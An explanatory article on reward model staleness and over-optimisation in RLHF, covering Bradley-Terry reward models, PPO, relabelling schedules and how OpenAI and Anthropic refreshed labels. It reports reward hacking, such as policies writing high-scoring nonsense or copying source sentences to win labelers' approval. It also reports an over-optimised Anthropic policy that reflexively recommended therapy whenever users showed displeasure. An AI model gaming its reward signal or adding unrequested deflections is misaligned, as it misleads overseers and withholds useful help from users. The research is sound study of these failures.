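# Reward model staleness and the upkeep cost of online RLHF

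## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to go stale?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Training takes far more judgements than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and use its judgements in place of human ones.

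The reward model learns from people's judgements of the answers they were shown. As the language model improves, its answers start to differ from those, and the reward model scores them less reliably. This loss of accuracy is called staleness. Developers can repair it by collecting judgements on the new answers and retraining the reward model, but they have to keep doing so, and it costs money each time. From 2023, many developers moved to methods that need no separate reward model, perhaps to avoid this upkeep, or perhaps to avoid PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF then relied on.

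### One pass of RLHF

The process starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer y given a prompt x.

Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. That choice is called a preference label. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected these labels. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. The labels were noisy, and Anthropic's own researchers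 agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Next the developers fit the reward model. They usually take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with the labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as e^r, the formula becomes

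P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score gap of 0 means a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten to every score would not change it, and a single score means nothing on its own.

Training then minimises, over all the labelled pairs, the loss

−log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

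Suppose the reward model scores one answer 3.2 and the other 2.2, which implies a 73% probability that a person will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person did choose it and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training therefore widens the gap between the scores when the person chose the higher-scoring answer, and narrows or reverses it when they didn't. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that reward models are usually trained for a single pass through the data, because further passes lead to overfitting. Training directly shapes scores only for answers like those in the labelled pairs, and the scores for other kinds of text depend on how the reward model generalises. At Anthropic, nearly all the pairs came from 52-billion-parameter models.

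In the last step the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that copy. It is the average, over answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. An answer that is now twenty times as probable as before contributes log 20, or about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 it loses 0.3 points of reward. Without such a penalty, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, language models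 often learn to produce high-scoring nonsense.

Developers have set the penalty at very different strengths. The team behind *Baichuan 2* (2023), a Chinese model family, lowered β from 0.2 to 0.005 during training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used 0.001. Since the KL divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, the total penalty was less than 0.1, and a score gap of 0.1 means the higher-scored answer is predicted to be preferred only 52.5% of the time. They thought they could perhaps have done without the penalty. Even a strong penalty only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. It adds no information about the new answers the policy produces, so someone still has to label them.

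### What PPO requires

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm for this last step until 2023. It needs new answers from the policy throughout training, which makes it slower than fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sampled answer, PPO computes an advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected. Another network, the value model, provides the expectation by predicting at each point in the answer how much reward is still to come. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. Developers commonly take one to four such steps on a batch before sampling new answers. To limit the change, PPO stops raising a token's probability once it reaches, say, 1.2 times what it was when the policy produced the token.

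A PPO run can therefore keep up to four models in memory. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's software for this kind of training, lists the policy and the value model, which both learn during the run, and the reference and reward models, which only produce outputs. Baichuan used the same four. When all are the same size, their weights take about four times the memory of the policy alone, and according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), developers often have to split models of more than 7 billion parameters across several processors. Developers also have more settings to get right. Baichuan's team, for instance, trained the value model for 20 steps before updating the policy.

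None of this updates the reward model, so a developer can run PPO without error against a reward model that no longer scores the policy's answers correctly.

### What "online", "offline" and "on-policy" mean

Writers on RLHF use "online" for several different arrangements, and in some of them no person labels anything after training has begun.

"Online" often means only that the policy learns from answers it has just produced. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* describes the dominant approach as generating answers with the current model, labelling them with a reward model, and training the policy on the result. Because the labels come from a frozen reward model, such a run can last for weeks and produce new answers throughout without any new human judgements.

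Other authors reserve "online" for training during which people continue to label data. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), offline RLHF has only the preference data collected beforehand, while online RLHF can collect more during training. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) makes the same distinction. By this definition, PPO against a frozen reward model is offline, although by the looser one it is a standard example of online training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses "offline RLHF" for fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it, because all the labelled pairs come from the initial policy.

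Updating the policy after every label would be far too expensive with a large language model, so developers collect labels in big batches between updates. Anthropic's version, iterated online RLHF, works in rounds. In each round, developers train the best policy they can, collect labels on its answers, mix them with the old labels, train a new reward model, and train a new policy against it. Then they start again. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this is not what "online" usually means, since each round produces a new model instead of continuing with the old one.

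*Efficient Exploration at Scale* calls the same pattern periodic RLHF and notes that shortening the period between rounds improves the resulting policy but requires training new models more often, until the computation becomes a burden. It proposes instead adjusting the existing reward model and policy a little at a time as labels arrive.

An offline method, as the term is used here, trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand. The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO) in its original form, which trains the policy directly on the pairs with a classification-style loss and no separate reward model. "On-policy" describes where the data came from: on-policy data are answers generated by the current policy or a very recent version of it, along with the labels on those answers. A fixed set of pairs can be on-policy when training starts and stop being so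 within a day, because training changes the policy.

Staleness depends on whether new labels come in, during a run or between rounds. New answers alone do not help, because a frozen reward model may misjudge them.

### Staleness, and two things that resemble it

A reward model is stale when it has lost accuracy on the current policy's answers because it learned from the answers of earlier or different models. Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. The reward model itself hasn't changed and would still give any old answer the same score as when its training ended, but it now has to score different answers.

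A reward model's accuracy can also fall for reasons other than staleness. As answers improve, for example, the two in a pair become harder for anyone to tell apart. Anthropic trained its final reward model on labels for answers from every generation of its models. It picked the preferred answer in 74% of held-out pairs from the earliest models and in 67% of those from the RLHF-trained ones. Because its training included fresh labels, staleness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A better test of staleness is to compare the accuracy of an old reward model with that of one trained on the current policy's answers, using the same pairs.

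Staleness also differs from over-optimisation, which is training against a reward model past the point where its score still rises but true quality falls. The fault there is in how far the policy was trained, though a stale reward model makes it more likely. Casper and colleagues write that the reward model tends to be inaccurate on exactly the outputs the policy will learn to produce, and that the usual remedy is to collect new labels after a certain number of training steps. Developers who do this too often waste information in the labels they already have, but if they wait too long, the policy starts producing outputs for which the scores are a poor guide to quality.

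Since about 2024, engineers have also used "staleness" for a different problem, which is training on answers from an older version of the policy. To keep their processors busy, many developers now generate answers on one set of machines and update the policy on another, so the policy that wrote an answer is several updates old by the time the answer reaches the training machines. *Probe the Harness* (2026) reproduces this by training a small model on batches it had generated a chosen number of updates earlier. The tasks are school mathematics problems, and the reward is a rule that checks the last number in the response. There is no reward model to go stale, and the rule stays equally correct throughout training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) also measures staleness in policy versions, and separates the lag that builds up while an answer is being written from the lag that builds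 up while it waits in a queue. Developers can partly correct for old samples by reweighting them by their probability under the newer policy, which requires no new labels. A stale reward model, however, can give the wrong score even to an answer the current policy has just written.

People's preferences change too. Casper and colleagues list this among the reasons why a reward function represents human values poorly, and Anthropic may have encountered a case of it. When comparison scores for some of its older models differed from those in an earlier study, the researchers suggested, as one possible cause, that crowdworkers had come to expect more after weeks of talking to better models. If preferences have changed, the old labels are now wrong, and developers could fix them by asking people to judge the old pairs again. Relabeling would not help a stale reward model, because its old labels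 are still right about the old answers and it lacks labels on the new ones.

### Upkeep or PPO?

A developer who replaced PPO with DPO in 2023 no longer had to sample during training or hold a value model and a separate reward model in memory. The switch also seemed to remove the need to update the reward model with new labels every few weeks. People were complaining about both burdens. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes iterated RLHF as expensive and time-consuming, and treats the instability of the training algorithm as a separate difficulty. DPO's popularity alone therefore does not show which burden developers wanted to avoid.

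A team can take on the burden of PPO without the burden of upkeep, or the reverse. If it runs PPO once, against a reward model it never retrains, it has no upkeep. If it instead collects fresh labels every month and trains on them with DPO, it pays for the labels but never runs PPO. Developers who gave up PPO should have kept training on old preference data if upkeep was the heavier burden, and kept buying new labels if PPO was.

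## Why does a reward model become less reliable as the policy improves?

A reward model can become less reliable for three reasons. It may be too simple to match people's preferences over every kind of answer. It may have seen too few excellent answers to learn what separates them. And training the policy favours whichever answers the reward model overrates. *Lecture 9*, Lambert's slides on over-optimisation, gives a similar list from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-inventor of PPO. All three problems tend to get worse as the policy's answers become less like the ones people labelled.

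### When longer stops being better

Suppose that the quality of an answer depends only on its length, L words, and equals

4 − ((L − 200)/100)².

The best answer has 200 words and a quality of 4. Answers of 100 or 300 words have a quality of 3, and an answer of 400 words has a quality of 0. People choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with quality in place of the score.

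The first policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, with every length equally common. Developers collect labels on pairs of these answers and fit a reward model restricted to be linear in answer length L. Over this range, quality rises by about 0.02 points per word on average, so the reward model learns a slope of about 0.02 and scores longer answers higher. It ranks every pair from this policy correctly, so a test on held-out pairs would show no errors.

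Developers then train the policy against this reward model, and the answers get longer. Once they run from 150 to 250 words, the longer answer in a pair is better only if the two lengths add up to less than 400. This holds for half the pairs, so the reward model ranks only half of them correctly. At 250 to 350 words, the shorter answer is always better, and the reward model ranks every pair incorrectly. Its scores keep rising throughout. If the scores match true quality at 100 words, the reward model overrates an answer of L words by ((L − 100)/100)². The error is at most 0.25 in its training range, but it is 1 at 200 words, 4 at 300 and 9 at 400.

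New labels partly fix this. If developers label pairs of answers 250 to 350 words long and refit the line on only those labels, the slope becomes −0.02 and the line ranks every pair in that range correctly. But it now ranks every pair of 50 to 150 words wrongly, so without another round of labels the policy would shorten its answers past 200 words and quality would fall again. Adding back an equal number of old labels makes the fit worse, because the two sets cancel out and the slope becomes zero. At 150 to 250 words, where the best answers are, even labels from that range give a slope of zero.

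| Length of answers | Old line, correct pairs | Line refitted on this range | Curve with the true shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 to 250 words | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 250 to 350 words | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Compared with a fresh line on the same pairs, the old line is completely stale at 250 to 350 words. It is not stale at all at 150 to 250 words, where the problem is that no straight line fits.

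A more flexible reward model, such as a quadratic curve, could fit the true shape. With unlimited labels on answers of 50 to 150 words, it would recover the whole curve, including the decline after 200 words, and would never need new labels. With a limited number, its accuracy beyond 150 words depends on how precisely developers can estimate a slight bend in the curve. With 1,000 labels, the fitted curve would typically put the best length anywhere between about 160 and 390 words, and with 10,000 labels, between about 180 and 230. A thousand labels on answers of 150 to 250 words would usually put it within about ten words of the true value.

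A neural network doesn't start with the correct relationship between an answer and its reward. Casper and colleagues point out that many different reward models can fit the same feedback, even with infinite data. One network's predicted reward might level off after 150 words while another's keeps rising, and the old labels aren't enough to tell which is right. A flexible network can represent either pattern, but somebody still has to judge the longer answers.

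*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses length as an illustration, and some of its optimised policies did write very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and similar methods, found that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length.

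### Why more of the old labels may not help

Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the inputs to a model change but the rule that connects inputs to labels stays the same. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to reward models. Their argument compares two sets of parameters:

- θ° gives the lowest expected loss on pairs of answers from the first policy. Developers with unlimited labels on those answers would end up here.
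- θ* gives the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy. This is the reward model they need now.

Since θ* is by definition the best choice for the current policy's answers,

loss on current answers(θ°) ≥ loss on current answers(θ*).

The two sides are generally equal only at the first training step, before the policy has changed. Labeling more of the first policy's answers cannot close the gap, because it brings the reward model closer to θ° rather than θ*. In the length example, θ° is a slope of 0.02, while θ* is a slope of −0.02 once answers reach 250 to 350 words.

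The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. If one did, it would give the lowest loss on any policy's answers, and a developer with enough labels could find it without relabelling. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which an "answer" is a pair of numbers, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own pairs dropped quickly, and true reward rose and then fell. A network that small was bound to satisfy the assumption. For a reward model with billions of parameters, it is less clear how much of the error comes from what the model cannot represent and how much from having too few labels.

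A changing policy does not always make the reward less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a language model judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The researchers trained a small policy against this reward for 100 steps on tasks with an answer key, which let them check all 25,600 sampled answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and a correct answer outscored an incorrect one about 96% of the time. The judge had seen none of these answers during calibration. It probably helped that correctness on such tasks does not depend on how the policy writes, and 100 steps is a short run.

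### Too few excellent answers to learn from

Early in training, a policy rarely writes an excellent answer. If excellent means the top 1% of its answers to a prompt, both answers in a pair will be excellent once in ten thousand pairs, so a set of 100,000 comparisons would contain about ten such pairs. Later, the policy routinely writes answers this good, and the reward model has to rank them after training on very few comparisons of that kind.

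Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out how much this matters. They rank the starting policy's answers to a prompt by true quality, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the reward model hands out the same scores but gives some of them to the wrong answers. Training with a KL penalty of strength β makes an answer with score u more probable in proportion to e^(u/β), so the trained policy's average true quality is

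∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where q(u) is the true rank of the answer that the reward model scores u. With β at 0.1, an answer at the top of the reward model's ranking counts about 148 times as much as one in the middle, and 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top tenth. The KL divergence by then is only about 1.3.

Zhang and colleagues also compute what happens if the reward model reverses part of the ranking. When it reverses the best answers, the policy's win rate looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. When it orders the best 10% correctly and reverses everything below, the win rate soon approaches what a perfect reward model would achieve. Accuracy averaged over all the old pairs can therefore be high even if the reward model is useless for further training, or low even if it would work well.

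Collecting more labels from the old policy helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show why with a simple model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels provide no information about any others. If quality follows a bell curve, even the best of those 2M answers beats the average by only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 raises that limit from 3.9 to 4.5, on the generous assumption that every answer suits every prompt. The amount of KL divergence worth allowing also grows only with log M, so ten times as many labels justify about 2.3 more nats.

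They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers from one fixed policy, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to choose the better answer. For their smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in peak true quality, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A plain log M fit about as well as the square root, so the exact form is uncertain, but peak quality clearly grows slowly with M. They did not test labels collected on a policy as it improves, which should do better because the answers being compared are better.

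### Training picks out the overrated answers

Every reward model scores some answers too high and others too low. Training the policy makes high-scoring answers more probable, so it produces more of the overrated answers and fewer of the underrated ones. This is a case of the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that it can occur even when a model is highly accurate on its training data.

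Gao and colleagues give the simplest version. Let the score be true quality plus an independent random error, with both following bell curves. An answer that scores s points above average is then, on average, better than average by

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If errors are half as spread out as quality, the fraction is 0.8, and an answer that scores 3 points above average is really about 2.4 points better. A freshly trained reward model has this problem too. But random error of this kind can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, since 0.8 of a rising score still rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found that extreme scores are rare in the reward models it examined, and proves that independent errors do not cause over-optimisation under such conditions. It suggests that the errors in Gao's experiments depended on quality, as they do in the length example,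 where the extra words that make an answer worse also raise its score.

A reward model can become less reliable even if the policy stays within the labelled range. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) fits a straight line to past data on treatments spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line predicts that treatment 1 has the best outcome, but its real outcome is zero. The line's average error on the past data can still be arbitrarily small, because the treatments it gets badly wrong can be a tiny share of the total.

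A riddle from Gao and colleagues shows the same thing in text. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, sampled many answers, and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. With 10 samples, that was "A sponge", which scored 0.23. With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90. A much larger reward model, standing in for human judgement, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though. With 30,000 samples, the top answer was a pothole, which the larger model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

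### Good answers are also harder to tell apart

Accuracy can also fall when the reward model is up to date. In the length example, an answer of 120 words is 0.36 points better than one of 100, and people choose it 59% of the time. An answer of 200 words is only 0.04 points better than one of 220, and people choose it 51% of the time. Even someone who knew the exact formula for quality would predict the choice in this second pair correctly only 51% of the time.

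To separate the two effects, developers need to know the highest accuracy a reward model could reach on the new pairs. They can estimate this ceiling by asking several people about each pair. Where 70% of people prefer one answer, no reward model can be right more than 70% of the time. The accuracy gap between the old reward model and a freshly trained one is due to staleness. The gap between the fresh model and the ceiling comes from what the model cannot represent or has too few labels to learn. The remaining gap, between the ceiling and 100%, comes from disagreement among people, which more labelling cannot remove.

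Difficulty also does much less harm than staleness. Choosing a 220-word response over a 200-word one lowers quality by 0.04 points, but choosing a 350-word response over a 250-word one, as the stale reward model does, lowers it by 2 points. A developer who looks only at accuracy could pay for new labels that would change little.

### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimised against a fixed reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back 10%, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers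 and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With true quality set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)
- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. In both methods, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly it later declines. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. They link a to selecting answers partly for random error in their scores, which makes true quality rise more slowly than the score.

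For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d. Quality peaks where this slope is zero, at d = a/(2b), and its value there is a²/(4b). Halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. At twice the peak distance, quality returns to its starting value.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b·e^(a/b − 1). Because a/b is in the exponent, small changes in b can greatly change the peak's position and height. If a/b is 3, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55. Reducing b by 10% moves the peak to about 106 and makes it about 26% higher. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

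Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples (a KL divergence of about 6), and the curve then correctly predicted new results for up to 60,000 samples (a divergence of about 10). Best-of-n and PPO cannot share one KL limit, however, because PPO needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

Larger reward models made the peak higher and moved it further out. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* stayed nearly constant while *b* fell steadily with reward model size. More labels also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same labels four times did not change true quality, but using four times as many labels improved it substantially.

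Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both reached their highest gold-standard reward at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty didn't increase the gold-standard reward at a given KL divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

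### When to collect new labels

The same curve gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, with a and b unchanged. Each round adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), so together the rounds give

d(a − b log d + b log k).

Collecting fresh labels over k rounds therefore adds b·d·log k to quality. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69·b·d, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. If each round costs c, in the same units as quality, the best number of rounds is b·d/c, so doubling b or halving c doubles it. Retraining does not reduce the random error that Gao and colleagues associate with a. They had not tested whether a and b stay constant from round to round, and they expected the formula to stop holding when rounds become very short.

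The length example shows both sides of the trade-off Casper and colleagues describe between relabelling too often and too rarely. If developers relabel when answers are 60 to 160 words long, every ranking would stay the same, and they would have paid to replace a reward model that could have guided more training. If they wait until answers reach 300 words, quality will have peaked at 4 and dropped back to 3, and they will have wasted computing time on training that made the policy worse.

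Retraining the reward model too often can do harm, even when it requires no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrained theirs at different intervals by reweighting the old labels, and longer intervals produced a better final policy. They suspect the cause is the value model, which restarts from scratch with each new reward model and gives poor estimates at first.

Developers cannot use the reward score to decide when to relabel, because it rises whether quality is rising or falling. Casper and colleagues suggest monitoring the KL divergence, or training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. In the length example, quadratic curves fitted to different sets of labels would agree at 100 words and diverge by 300, which would be a useful warning. This check would miss the problem if the models were straight lines, because they would still agree at 300 words even though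 they were all wrong.

Waiting too long can also make errors harder to correct. When new labels come from the policy's own answers, features that the reward model overrates become common in the data, and features that it underrates disappear. If every answer is 350 words long, collecting more labels won't reveal that 200 words would be better, because labelers never see a shorter answer.

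## How did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta keep their reward models up to date?

All three companies collected labels on newer policies' answers and retrained the reward model on old and new labels together. In 2019, OpenAI retrained its reward model in the middle of a PPO run, found this too hard to manage, and switched to collecting labels in large batches. Anthropic released a new policy to its crowdworkers about once a week in 2022. Meta collected labels in 14 weekly batches for Llama 2-Chat, which it released in 2023.

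### Retraining in the middle of a run

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a style that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. Labelers hired through Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

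To keep the reward model from going stale, the researchers went on collecting labels during PPO in some runs. A run produced 2 million outputs, and by the nth output they wanted

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number at the start and N the number at the end. Under this formula, half of the additional labels arrive in the first 29% of the run and three-quarters by the midpoint. If the labelers fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up.

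The researchers trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times during the run, evenly spaced by number of labels. With 60,000 labels in total, they retrained it about every 3,000. Each time, they started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected by then.

For comparison, they trained other policies with the same number of labels, all collected on the starting policy's outputs. Labelers then compared the two kinds of policy on 1,024 texts per task, with three people judging each text.

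| Task | Labels per policy | Texts on which the policy with fresh labels won |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

Fresh labels made no clear difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data, and 20,000 labels on the starting policy's outputs worked hardly better than 5,000. If a reward model can learn to identify cheerful prose from a few thousand examples, it may also be able to identify it in a later policy's outputs.

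Fresh labels seem to have helped with summaries, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts instead of 64%. Training runs varied a lot, and repeating them with human labelers was expensive. Among the policies with fresh labels, the one with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts. Doubling the labels probably didn't make the policy worse, so chance differences between runs could be about as large as the apparent benefit of fresh labels. On news articles, word overlap with human-written summaries was three points higher with fresh labels, but the researchers warn that this gain may be largely noise.

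The labels themselves had a more serious problem. The summarising policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and on Reddit posts labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers think some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. Labelers and researchers chose the same output out of four less than half the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Fresh labels can't correct labelers' mistakes, because they only keep a reward model in line with what labelers choose.

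### Why OpenAI switched to batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels continuously was hard because label collection, reward model training and policy training all ran as one system. A bug in any part broke the whole run, and it was difficult to change one part at a time. To find a fault, the researchers often had to switch to a fixed set of labels, fix the problem, and switch back.

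Quality control suffered most. Scale had to return labels quickly, and by the time it identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Scale tested its labelers by mixing in questions on which several trusted people had agreed, but these questions used the starting policy's outputs. As the policy changed, they began to look different from the real questions, so a labeler could in principle tell which ones were tests.

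The researchers proposed collecting labels in batches instead and freezing the reward model during each PPO run. This gives developers time to check labels before using them, and lets them repair one part of the system without stopping the others. But the reward model can go stale during a run, and nobody corrects it until the next batch.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining their models on all the data collected so far. They called this an offline setting, although they kept collecting labels on newer policies. They trained the labelers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary comparisons.

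OpenAI's researchers trained four generations of reward model during their summarization project. They trained the first on about 10,800 comparisons, which involved only human-written summaries and the outputs of one early model, and the last on almost 65,000. They chose which policies to sample based on what seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan. According to the counts in their appendix, about 23% of the final comparisons included a summary from a PPO-trained policy.

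Some of these labels covered summaries from a policy about as far from the starting point as the final policy would be. In about 8,300 comparisons, both summaries came from the same PPO-trained policy, at a KL divergence of either 9.4 or 19 from the starting point. The final policy of that size ended at 18. When Stiennon and colleagues deliberately optimised policies much further against the third reward model, people liked the summaries less even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model tended to favour the summaries that people liked less.

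They also checked whether the labelers' own standards were changing. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from the same supervised model and human-written ones, and tracked how often the labelers chose each. The proportion stayed roughly constant. This check takes little extra labeling and can distinguish a change in people's preferences from reward model staleness, because it compares the same two sources of summaries each time.

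OpenAI next applied the method to a much wider range of requests in InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers produces 6 comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the full set contained between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Longer rankings are an efficient way to collect labels, but those labels don't cover answers from later policies.

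The InstructGPT team noted that developers can keep updating the reward model indefinitely by collecting comparisons on the best current policy. But most of the team's own comparisons came from policies not yet trained with PPO, so InstructGPT came close to running PPO without updating the reward model. The prompts were more up to date than the answers, since many of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT. The team used a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation.

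### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic regularly updated its reward models as part of training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, the researchers split their labels in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other to score the policy's answers. The two reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other.

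This test detects errors that come from the particular labels in one half of the data. The researchers acknowledge that it can miss errors both reward models share. Such errors are likely here because both halves came from the same older models. The researchers attributed the unreliable scores to a lack of labelled high-scoring answers, and decided to use better policies to produce them.

Anthropic collected answers from three kinds of model. The first was a language model trained to imitate how it behaved when its prompt included examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The second was the same model with rejection sampling, in which it wrote several answers, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the first set of labels chose which to show. This gave crowdworkers better answers to compare before any reinforcement learning. The third was a series of policies trained with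 RLHF, which Anthropic updated roughly once a week for about five weeks.

| Source of answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (base) | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies (online) | 22,000 | none | 67% |

The weekly rounds produced an average of about 4,400 comparisons each, which makes the online set the smallest of the three.

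RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike. If crowdworkers saw only the latest policy, they would compare a narrow range of answers, and some of the reward model's mistakes would never come up. To reduce this problem, Anthropic deployed several policies at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different rounds. That also let the researchers compare the policies while they collected labels.

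Anthropic's loop refreshed only the helpfulness labels. For harmlessness, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of its two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The resulting labels covered bad behaviour thoroughly but had few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, and collecting more labels the same way would not have fixed this. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies suggested therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness, where the policy's scores had reached the upper end of the range in the labelled data. They planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply in future work.

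### Did Anthropic's fresh labels help?

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to policies trained only on the base and rejection-sampling data. But the newer policies had about 20% more training data, and Anthropic had also improved the training settings, for example by doubling the reward model's context window.

The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and had crowdworkers compare versions of both policies from different points in training.

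Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The researchers plot the two policies' Elo scores but do not state the size of the gap in the text. Elo is the rating system used in chess, in which a gap of 100 points means the stronger player wins about 64% of the time.

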